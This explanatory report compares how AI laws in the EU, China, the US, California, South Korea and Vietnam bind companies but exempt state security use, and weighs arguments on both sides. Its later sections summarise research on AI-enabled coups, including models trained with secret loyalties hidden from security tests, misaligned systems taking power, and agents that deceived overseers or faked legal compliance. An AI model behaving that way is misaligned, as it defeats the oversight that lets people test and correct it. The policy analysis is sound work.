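# Regulating AI companies while exempting the state, and what this means for model alignment and international safety agreements

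## How AI law treats companies and the state differently

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly place duties on the organisations that build, sell or deploy it. Many of these laws do not cover the state's own military and intelligence use, and some are so narrow that they also leave out police forces and ordinary ministries. A state exemption is any rule, or effect of a rule, that frees government use of AI from duties that companies must meet.

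The French company Mistral AI offers general-purpose language models to the public and also supplies the French state. In January 2026, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded it a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to its models, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Marchandon reported that the models will run on France's own infrastructure and that Mistral will fine-tune them (train them further) on defence data.

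When Mistral offers a model to the public, the European Union's AI Act requires it to document the model and publish a summary of the training data. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the same model has heavier duties, because the Act counts recruitment as a high-risk use. But when Mistral supplies a system exclusively for defence, neither Mistral nor the defence ministry has any duties under the Act, even though the underlying model may be nearly the same in all three cases.

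### What sets a model's behaviour, and how states obtain one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators tend to judge it by the computing power used in training. South Korea's law, for instance, imposes extra duties for models trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) if they also meet other conditions, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

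Developers make such a model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text on an enormous collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and skill but no settled way of behaving. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it tends to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and decline some requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. The alignment target is the behaviour and values the developer is aiming for, and training gets the model close to it but doesn't fully reach it.

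A usage policy is a contract that limits what customers may do with the model, and the developer enforces it by warning customers or cutting off their access. The policy is separate from the model's training, so a model may perform a task that the policy forbids or refuse one that it allows. A government that wants fewer limits therefore has to change both the policy and the model's trained refusals. An "any lawful use" term in the contract overrides the usage policy and permits any legal use, but it does not change the refusals. To change those, the government needs a government version of the model, which the developer trains or configures to refuse less, or differently, for state customers.

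States can buy a model, adapt one that is openly available, or build their own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI for defence and intelligence, provides for all three routes. It directs agencies to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" and lets them "develop AI technologies internally" where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The route determines who sets the model's behaviour. A purchased model comes with the developer's training and, unless the contract changes it, the developer's usage policy. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its learned parameters, the state can retrain it on its own machines, and the developer has no practical way to stop it. A state that builds its own model chooses the alignment target itself. A law that binds only companies therefore influences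 state use most when the state buys a model, and very little when it builds one.

### Exemption by purpose: the European Union

A law's scope clause determines whom and what the law covers. In the AI Act, the relevant clause is Article 2(3), which *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) quotes and criticises. The clause's first paragraph preserves the member states' powers "concerning national security". The second exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is doing the work.

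The exemption therefore extends to private suppliers. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, makes this explicit with the words "whether it is a public or private entity". Strictly, the Act exempts a purpose rather than the state, so a contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is exempt, just as the army is.

The word "exclusively" pulls the other way, and the recital works through the mixed cases:

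- If a military system later serves civilian or police purposes, even temporarily, it comes under the Act, and whoever uses it that way has to make it comply.
- If a supplier sells one system for both defence and civilian use, the supplier must meet the Act's requirements, although a security agency's own use of the system stays exempt.
- If an army takes up a product that was on sale for civilian purposes only, the army's use is exempt, with or without modification.

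The Act always treats law enforcement as civilian, so it applies to a police force that uses facial recognition in an ordinary criminal case.

The line between exempt and regulated uses is hard to maintain in practice. Constantino and van der Linden point out that "national security" has no uniform meaning across Europe and is sometimes stretched to cover police intelligence units. They also doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance when a military system moves to a prison or a riot squad. The Act's wording on private suppliers also arguably conflicts with EU case law. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that the national security exception covers only what governments do without involving private actors.

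### Exemption by audience: China

China has no unified AI law. The national legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft is public, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The main rule for chatbots and similar products is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

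Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It exempts organisations that research, develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The list of these organisations includes industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and professional bodies, and ends in "etc." It does not mention the army, the police or the ministries. The Measures do not cover the internal models of an intelligence agency or a bank, because the public cannot use them.

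The test also covers the state, at least on paper. Article 22 defines providers as "organizations and individuals" that offer generative AI services, with no exception for public bodies, so a city government that offers its residents a chatbot appears to have a provider's duties. Those duties include upholding the "core socialist values", the official list of values in Article 4, and, for services that could sway public opinion, completing a security assessment and filing with the authorities. It is unclear whether a regulator would ever penalise a city government.

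The history of the clause suggests that shielding the state was not its main purpose. The April 2023 draft was not limited to public-facing services. Regulators narrowed it within three months, after comments from companies, academics and others, and the change suited the government's wish for industry to adopt the technology. Chinese AI regulation also does not always depend on whether a service is offered to the public. The Legal 500 describes trial rules, in force since March 2026, under which an organisation's internal ethics committee reviews most of its AI activities, so work that never reaches the public may still need a review.

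### A separate rulebook: the United States

The US federal government regulates its own use of AI through two sets of executive instructions. In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to adopt AI while keeping safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum exempts AI that is part of a "National Security System", as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* notes. The term roughly covers government computer systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

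The same boundary limits what outsiders can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list their AI uses but exempts AI used "as a component of a National Security System or within the Intelligence Community".

Security agencies have their own rules. Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), either the civilian memorandum or the framework would govern "all AI use by federal agencies". In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum to which that framework belonged, along with its "associated guidance". It also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

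The state has its own rules for AI, and the 2024 framework prohibited certain uses outright. But a president can replace these rules with a signature, and NSPM-11 expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, criticizes the new memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* for giving agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions.

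### Laws that address only developers

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, shows how a law can leave government uncovered while barely mentioning it. The statute covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of models using very large amounts of computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Organisations that only use a model, including hospitals and intelligence agencies, have no duties under the law.

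The EU AI Act exempts a defence supplier that builds only for defence, but under SB 53 a Californian developer that sells its public model to the Pentagon must still publish its framework and its report on that model. Those duties apply to the developer whatever the customer's purpose. SB 53 makes one express concession by leaving lawful activity of the federal government out of its definition of catastrophic risk, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. California had little choice about federal agencies anyway, because the US Constitution prevents a state from regulating the federal government's own operations.

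### South Korea, Vietnam and the clauses side by side

Two newer Asian laws follow the European pattern. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, excludes AI that is used only for national defence or security and is designated by presidential decree, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. This exemption is narrower in form than Europe's because the government has to specify what it covers. Outside the exemption, the law covers some state uses of AI. Its definition of "high-impact AI", as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations and decisions by public bodies, such as those on eligibility. However, the duties fall on those who provide AI products and services. Shin & Kim note that the Act does not regulate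 users, so when the police buy a face-matching system, the supplier probably has most of the legal obligations.

In January 2026 a cross-party group of 33 South Korean lawmakers proposed a separate law for defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). If it passes, defence AI will have its own rules instead of an exemption based on its purpose.

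Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. In VGP's translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 1(2) excludes activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes". The law otherwise applies to organisations in general, which, as worded, includes ministries. The translation does not make clear whether "security" covers everyday policing.

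| Law | Decisive words or rule | What falls outside | Do private firms benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Defence and national security uses; ordinary policing stays in | Yes, when they supply or act for those purposes |
| China, Interim Measures, Article 2 | "to provide services to the public" | Any use without a public service, by anyone | Yes, for all internal use |
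| US federal rules, M-25-21 and NSPM-11 | Exception for a "National Security System" | Security systems leave the civilian rulebook and enter another | Not directly; the rules address agencies |
| California, SB 53 | "trained or initiated the training" | All users, public and private | Yes, if they only use models |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 4(2) | Exclusively for defence or security, by presidential decree (paraphrase) | Designated defence and security AI | Yes, for designated systems |
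| Vietnam, AI law, Article 1(2) | "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes" | Defence, security and cipher activities | Yes, for those activities |

### Where "strict on firms, light on the state" fits

A common shorthand for all this is that governments are strict on firms and light on the state. It fits European defence and intelligence best. There a company that sells to the public faces a long and detailed statute, and a defence ministry's use of the same technology faces none of it. Even so, the shorthand misses the defence contractor, a firm that shares the exemption, and the police force or welfare office, a part of the state that does not. (The Act does soften several duties for law enforcement, as Verfassungsblog notes.)

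China regulates AI products that the public can use, but its Interim Measures do not cover what companies do internally. In April 2026 the internet regulator began a nationwide campaign against, among other things, AI services that had skipped the mandatory filing, according to The Legal 500. Article 2 exempts the state in effect, although its wording contains no such exemption. This distinction is easy to miss when China is used as the standard example of a state that exempts itself.

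The United States is the weakest example of a government regulating AI companies while exempting itself, because on paper Washington is stricter with its civil service than with the companies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that an executive order of June 2026 sets up a review of frontier models before release, but developers submit their models voluntarily. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Civilian federal agencies, by contrast, must follow instructions on how to use AI.

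### What the dispute is about

Defenders of the exemptions argue that security agencies need separate rules because their work depends on secrecy and speed, they already answer to commanders, courts and parliaments, and a law designed for commercial products would fit them poorly. Critics want the law to bind the state too, because the state can detain, watch and kill people, and its errors and abuses do more damage than a faulty product. Others would regulate developers first. They argue that only a few companies train frontier models and governments buy from them, so safety duties that apply during training would protect people whoever uses the model. They add that legislators can impose these duties without first overcoming opposition from the security services.

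Much of the disagreement is over a factual question, whether constitutions, data protection law and the law of war already restrain state use of AI in practice. If they do, exempting the state from one AI statute matters much less than if they don't. In the United States, people also disagree about who should decide which uses are lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks whether it should be the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress.

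Governments also influence the models themselves, through rules on what a model may say or which values its answers must reflect, and through the terms on which they buy. Tests on actual models are needed to determine how far such demands alter the alignment target, and whether they make models less safe or merely more agreeable to officials. The last disputed point is how states can work together, or reach agreements, to reduce severe risks from frontier models. An agreement that binds only companies would leave each government free to build in secret what it forbids its companies to build, and the other parties would need a way to verify that this is not happening.

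## The case for separate rules for security agencies

Several groups defend the exemptions. EU member states insisted on one when negotiating the AI Act. Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, prefer to write their own rules for military AI. Cheverton (2025) warns in a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, that civil AI law affects defence even where an exemption exists. Some American commentators believe that elected governments, not company executives, should decide how an army uses AI.

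These defenders often conflate arguing that security agencies should have different rules, suited to their work, with arguing that they should have as few rules as possible.

British workplace safety law already treats the military differently from other employers. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Applying health and safety legislation to the Ministry of Defence and cadets*, the main safety statute applies to the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the armed forces, but the Defence Secretary can claim exemptions for national security, though this rarely happens. The ministry cannot be prosecuted, so the regulator can issue a formal "Crown Censure" instead. Where the legislation does not apply, the MOD's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026) commits the department to outcomes "at least as good as" those the law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable. Advocates of exempting the state from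 AI law could propose the same standard or a much looser one.

### National security belongs to the member states

The EU has only the powers its members have given it by treaty, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If an intelligence agency's use of AI is a matter of national security, the EU has no power to regulate it, and the exemption in the EU AI Act only restates a limit that already existed. The legislators gave this reason in Recital 24. Cheverton agrees, and writes that the Act "could never" apply directly to military AI.

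France pushed hardest for the exclusion of security and defence. According to leaked minutes of ambassadors' meetings reported in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), the French representative said on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed the French position. France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the military.

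The weak point of this case is how far "national security" extends. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher, points out on Verfassungsblog that the EU's Court of Justice reads security exceptions to EU law strictly, and that its 2020 ruling kept activities involving private companies outside the exception. The AI Act largely regulates companies and their products, and a treaty that bars the EU from regulating a spy agency's operations does not obviously bar it from regulating the market in which the agency's suppliers sell. Amnesty International (2023) objected in an open letter to any "blanket" exemption for national security.

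Supporters of the exemption can reply that it doesn't legalize anything that other laws prohibit. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer and strong critic of how states use algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches on the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, said, however, that oversight under these laws mostly begins after a violation and that the people affected are often poorly placed to complain.

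Even if the treaty argument succeeds, it only settles who should legislate. If France alone is responsible for its national security, then France should write the rules, and a government that blocks EU rules without adopting its own needs another justification. The argument does not apply in Britain or China, where one national legislature can regulate both civil and military AI.

### Public checks would expose secrets

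The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to register them in a public EU-wide database. An intelligence agency could hardly comply, because a hostile service could read the entry for a system that spots suspicious travel patterns and learn what to avoid. Defenders of the exemption conclude that the agency must stay outside the scheme. Recital 24 similarly refers, in more general terms, to the "operational needs of national security activities".

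Cheverton adds that a register could easily leave out models built for defence, but might still list the commercial or open-source models they are based on. A hostile state with access to the register could then learn something about the military tools.

This reasoning may justify keeping the results of a check secret, but it doesn't justify skipping the check, because cleared inspectors could examine a secret system and a closed register could list it. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons made this objection in December 2023, telling the British government that there were "established ways" of handling sensitive material and that secrecy must not become a way to "sidestep accountability". In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the government promised to share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament "via appropriate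 mechanisms".

In that reply, the government accepts that people outside the ministry can scrutinise secret work. The remaining dispute is over who decides which information is suitable, and for now the ministry does. The committee also said it had not yet found the transparency that the government claimed. The government accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel. Secrecy is therefore a reason for a rulebook with closed checks, but not for dropping the checks.

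### The law of war fits better

Defence ministries' main argument is that suitable law already exists. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armies may use force, whatever the weapon. Product safety law assumes that a product should not injure anyone, which makes little sense for a missile. On this argument, a civil AI statute would add confusion and very little protection. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force, and the UK Government describes IHL as "effective, proven and technology-agnostic".

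Britain applies this law partly through Article 36 reviews. Before it fields a new weapon, the Ministry of Defence must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. Developers can expect another review if an update materially changes the system. The government admits that systems that keep learning after deployment may strain this process.

In addition to the treaties, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has its own directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, which covers uses from target recognition to language models in human resources. Teams must take legal advice at the start of a project and make clear which people are responsible for the system. They should adopt civil standards where possible and then deal with the "military delta", the ways in which military use differs. If the MOD buys a civilian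 robot, for example, the team must identify how military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for and test its AI for any loss of performance. It should pay particular attention to deliberate interference by an enemy. By 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer responsible for these rules, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

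But much of what security agencies do is not war. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that weapons also have uses outside armed conflict, yet the debate had dealt mainly with international humanitarian law. An intelligence service that searches its own citizens' messages is even further removed from armed conflict. Cheverton similarly says that the law of armed conflict covers operational military use, while civil law may decide questions of liability elsewhere.

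Defenders can answer that directives such as JSP 936 fill the gap, because they also apply in peacetime and to back-office work. But the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The directive also lets teams tailor its requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points to another weakness. A model that tested well can fail six months into use as conditions change, yet the directive only requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate".

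Ben Thompson, a technology analyst on the defenders' own side, raises a more damaging objection. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he calls the concept of international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. If he is right, IHL does very little to constrain an army that its government has exempted from civil law. The UK Government would answer that it secures compliance through the chain of command and the rules of engagement, which don't depend on a foreign court. That is a fair answer for an army with good discipline and honest reviews, but it also shows that the argument for exemption depends on another set of rules being in force and so cannot justify having none.

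### Elected governments should decide, not companies

This argument became prominent in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models and the US government designated it a "supply chain risk". CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* reports that the dispute went to court. Stratechery quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, asking, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?"

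Luckey argues that any limit on military AI is vague. Someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and those decisions amount to military policy. Because voters can remove politicians but not a chief executive, he concludes that the government should decide and that a supplier's usage policy should not overrule it. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) sees this as a case against "corporatocracy". Anthropic itself accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, although it kept its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

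Thompson distinguishes his own argument from Luckey's. He thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, no government will tolerate a private company controlling it independently. This is more a prediction about what states will do than an argument that they should.

Critics doubt that the democratic process works as Luckey says it does. Gruber sides with elected leaders but observes that Congress has been absent from the dispute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" would remove a layer of accountability. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, objects that people may judge a decision's outcome as well as the process behind it. Someone can believe in elected government and still think a particular surveillance programme is wrong.

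Defenders of separate rules have some evidence that Congress is involved. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees put AI provisions in their versions of the 2026 defence bill. These direct the secretary to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee and assess models. But such provisions mostly require the department to write its own rules. Thompson, who shares the unease about surveillance, goes further, calling for new laws and stronger oversight.

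His remedy fits the argument better than an exemption does. If the people's representatives should decide, they can exercise that control by passing a law that limits the Pentagon. Luckey's point is an argument against limits that a company sets by contract, not against limits that a legislature sets. The point is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to secrecy, because voters cannot punish a government for something they never hear about. The more an agency keeps secret, the more it needs overseers with security clearances who can act on the voters' behalf.

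### Restraint would help rivals

The last argument has three premises:

- Rival states will not limit their own military AI.
- The side that adopts AI faster gains a military advantage.
- Rules slow adoption down.

A state that binds itself therefore becomes weaker, and nobody becomes safer.

The UK Government uses a limited version of this argument. It refused the Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, partly because it thought others would treat a definition as the first step to a ban. It argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while "actively pursuing unsafe and irresponsible use cases". Its reply also repeated Britain's commitment to IHL, so it was rejecting a new limit while keeping the existing ones. A minister took the same position in June 2025. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* records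 him calling compliance with IHL "absolutely essential". A defence review's warning that competitors were unlikely to share Britain's ethical standards also came up in the exchange.

The argument has gone much further in Washington. In a January 2026 memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He told officials to get the newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks. Most American rules written specifically for military AI are executive instructions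 rather than statutes, so the board may be able to waive many of them.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that cutting rules improves security. He argues that leads in AI don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and that a race without safeguards ends with states deploying systems they cannot control. His argument about leads is stronger than his argument about the effect of rules on development. Much of the research on regulation and innovation that he draws on concerns environmental law, and its findings may not apply to military approval processes.

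On the first point, Hegseth's memorandum suggests that if a lead lasts only months, an army that takes a year to approve each model will never have one, which is why he set the 30-day target. This is a good reason to test faster but a poor one to test less, because a commander who relies on an unreliable system also loses the advantage. In its directive, the Ministry of Defence similarly denies that ethics is a barrier to innovation and says that considering ethical problems early helps teams deliver military advantage.

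Of the five arguments, only rivalry could support having no rules at all. The other four depend on some rules or some overseer remaining. If speed is what matters, every rule that takes time to follow is a burden, including the army's own directives, and the argument provides no limit on which of them to remove. A government can set a limit, as Britain does with international humanitarian law, but it has to justify that limit on other grounds.

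### How civil rules reach defence anyway

Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at the MOD, thinks defence officials put too much faith in exemptions. She worries that civil law will accidentally hamper the armed forces. She calls the boundaries of the exemptions "porous" at best, because civilians and soldiers use much the same technology, and she describes three ways civil law could affect the armed forces despite the exemptions.

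Civilian law can change which AI products are available to security agencies. A few companies dominate general-purpose AI, so a rule that changes what they build also changes what an army can buy. Restrictions on police use of AI could shrink the market for surveillance tools and make them more expensive for intelligence agencies. Privacy and copyright law could limit the data for training future models.

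Courts can also extend the effect of a civil statute. A ruling might restrict AI in domestic counterterrorism or make a ministry liable for harm outside military operations. Cheverton expects litigation over the AI Act's provisions on police profiling and facial recognition, which could create uncertainty for developers whose tools serve both police and security agencies.

Her third concern is cost. When technical standards differ between countries, or between civil and military buyers, someone in the supply chain pays for the extra compliance work. Limits on moving data across borders could make joint projects between allies more expensive.

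On this view, the exemption is narrower than it looks. For example, the French armed forces' own use of a Mistral model is exempt, but civil duties and copyright law still apply to Mistral when it develops the underlying public model. Cheverton proposes that defence officials help make civil rules and share civil technical standards and safety tools wherever they can, which would bring military rules closer to civil ones.

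Her evidence is weaker than her reasoning. The paper, which the AI company PrimerAI sponsored, mostly lists effects that "could" follow, and she calls the list a first cut. In one actual case she gives, Apple withheld AI features from European consumers, but it blamed an EU competition law, not the AI Act.

A critic of the exemptions could accept everything Cheverton describes and still be dissatisfied, because duties on Mistral don't regulate what an army or a spy agency does with a model, and they give no remedy to a person whom the agency wrongly identifies. A state can also avoid some of the effects of these duties by building its own model. Cheverton's best answer is that states depend on the few companies at the frontier, and Hegseth's demand for the newest commercial models suggests that even the richest military depends on them.

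## The case for binding the state as well

Two groups of critics want the law to govern what security agencies do with AI as well as what companies sell them. Digital-rights organisations worry about how governments will use AI against people. AI safety researchers worry about models that act against their operators' intentions and about officials who could use AI to take power.

### Coercive power and an elastic exemption

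The civil-liberties argument for binding the state rests on its greater coercive power. If a camera system misidentifies someone, a shop can throw her out, but the police can lock her up and a border agency can deport her.

Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing and border control, says in its study *Automating Authority* that the harm will fall mainly on marginalised and racialised people. Discrimination already affects policing in Europe, and Statewatch warns that AI could reinforce it while making the results look objective. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's migration and policing databases, is building tools to profile travellers, yet Statewatch notes that the AI Act exempts large EU databases until 2030.

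The groups also complain that governments can stretch "national security" to cover almost anything. Among the uses of AI that the AI Act bans is police use of facial recognition to identify passers-by in real time, apart from listed exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. The national security exemption covers the Act's bans too, so an intelligence service could run the same cameras without breaking the Act.

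The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a legal advocacy group, warned of this while the Act was still a draft. Its *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* cites Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold nominally for national security. Governments allegedly also used and abused it in ordinary law enforcement. The example shows how loosely governments apply the national security label, though it is weak evidence about AI itself. ECNL adds that developers will not distinguish between a tool for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat.

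ECNL also answers the treaty argument, saying that the Act sets minimum standards for products and leaves each state free to make its own security policy. Most of these standards require a system to be accurate, robust and secure, which an intelligence agency should want anyway. This reply works well for the technical requirements but less well for the bans, because a ban on live facial recognition does limit how a state protects itself.

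ECNL's amendment, which seven other organisations endorsed, kept an exemption for defence operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Governments would have had to show that each national security exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, and other EU law would still have applied. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), ECNL and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, called for states to assess the risks and impact of military and security systems before deploying them and throughout their use.

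Legislators rejected the narrower wording. Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space* summarises ECNL's later assessment of the finished Act, which said governments could now introduce mass biometric surveillance by invoking national security. ECNL also found weaknesses where the Act does apply. A consumer group can complain on behalf of people harmed by a credit-scoring system, but no group can do so for protesters scanned by police using facial recognition. Police and migration authorities also don't have to tell the public whether they use risky AI.

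Most of this evidence concerns what the law permits. These groups do not identify a government that has used the exemption to run a banned system, and Statewatch says of its own study that there are "no smoking guns". But the bans have applied only since February 2025, and an agency running a banned system would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### When AI replaces the people a coup needs

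An AI model poses safety risks whether a company or a ministry runs it. It may be misaligned, with goals or habits its developer did not intend, or someone may misuse it to do harm. These risks may be greater in a ministry, where officials can connect the model to weapons, police databases or intercepted messages. If the law requires companies to test their models but exempts the state, the model with the most power over people may get the least scrutiny.

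This problem is a little smaller when a ministry buys a model, because the developer has usually run its own tests on it. Those tests provide less evidence about a government version, and none about a model that the state builds in secret.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, take the argument about misuse furthest. They wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, and its subject is how a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The reasoning goes as follows:

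1. Anyone who seizes power by force needs many other people. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, and officials have to run the ministries the next morning. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, even when the courts can do nothing.
2. AI may come to outperform human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as military operations, administration, strategy and hacking. It could then do the work of those soldiers and officials.
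3. A leader who has such systems no longer needs the consent of the people they replace. What matters is whom the systems obey, and a few people may be able to decide that.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which those few people could gain control. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI developer could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it hides during security tests and acts on once the army has deployed it. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons until nobody can stop them. The coup could be a military takeover, or a leader already in office could dismantle the checks on his power bit by bit.

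A law that binds only companies would do little about the open replacement of staff, because the government does that with its own systems and its own orders. Secret loyalties and exclusive access can begin inside a company, so the report asks for rules on both sides. Developers should forbid their models to assist a coup, write that into government contracts and have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. For state use, the main recommendations are:

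- Government AI should not serve the interests of a party or a person.
- Armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control everything.
- No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.
- Legislatures as well as the executive should have the technical staff to oversee frontier projects.

The authors also advise governments against merging frontier development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

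The first step of the argument is the strongest, since coups do fail when troops stay in barracks. The second is a forecast. No army can yet fight without soldiers, and even an automated one would need people to maintain the machines and supply them with fuel and power. A sceptic could say that states will notice the danger long before they hand that much over to machines. The authors reply, in effect, that the handover will be gradual and each step will look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. The Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of release, which makes this easier to believe. If the authors are right, legislators need to act while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders, because a leader with a loyal automated army has no reason to accept new limits.

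A participant in the online discussion of the report linked this danger to misalignment. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the systems to carry it out and cannot easily use people to keep them in check, so a misaligned system would have a good opportunity to take power for itself.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

If refusal by soldiers and officials protects the public, one remedy is to build refusal into the machines that replace them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The paper's concern is "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their users want, legal or not. An agent lacks the conscience or fear of prison that may restrain a human henchman, unless its developer trains it to behave as if it had them.

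Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents. Agents would not become legal persons or gain rights, but a court could find that an agent had broken the law. Developers would train agents to refuse instructions that violate a core set of legal requirements, even instructions from the agent's own user. This duty is modeled on that of soldiers, who must generally obey orders but must refuse those that are manifestly illegal.

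*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that, before a state entrusts AI agents with government power, someone verify that they will obey the law "even when instructed not to". Checking in advance matters more for the state than for companies. An injured person can sue a company afterwards, but governments and officials often have immunity, and the prosecutors who might charge an official usually work for the same government.

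Law-following agents would restore some of the resistance to unlawful orders that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. An agent that refuses to arrest opposition politicians without a warrant does what a conscientious police officer would have done. Developers alone can't guarantee this, because a state can retrain an open-weight model to remove the refusals or order a government version without them. The duty to use law-following agents therefore has to bind the state as well.

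Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal basis for the idea but doubts that it is technically feasible. She finds that legal systems, including Spain's, already recognise entities that have duties without being full legal persons. But she points to experiments in which capable agents deceived their overseers and ignored explicit prohibitions. An agent might obey the law during testing and break it later, which she calls "performative compliance". She recommends tests designed to catch this and monitoring after deployment. Her objection is especially serious for secret loyalties, because a model trained to hide one would also try to pass a test of whether it follows the law.

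Even supporters are cautious. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report with 32 authors, describes the technology as only "plausibly desirable".

### When the regulator also wants the capability

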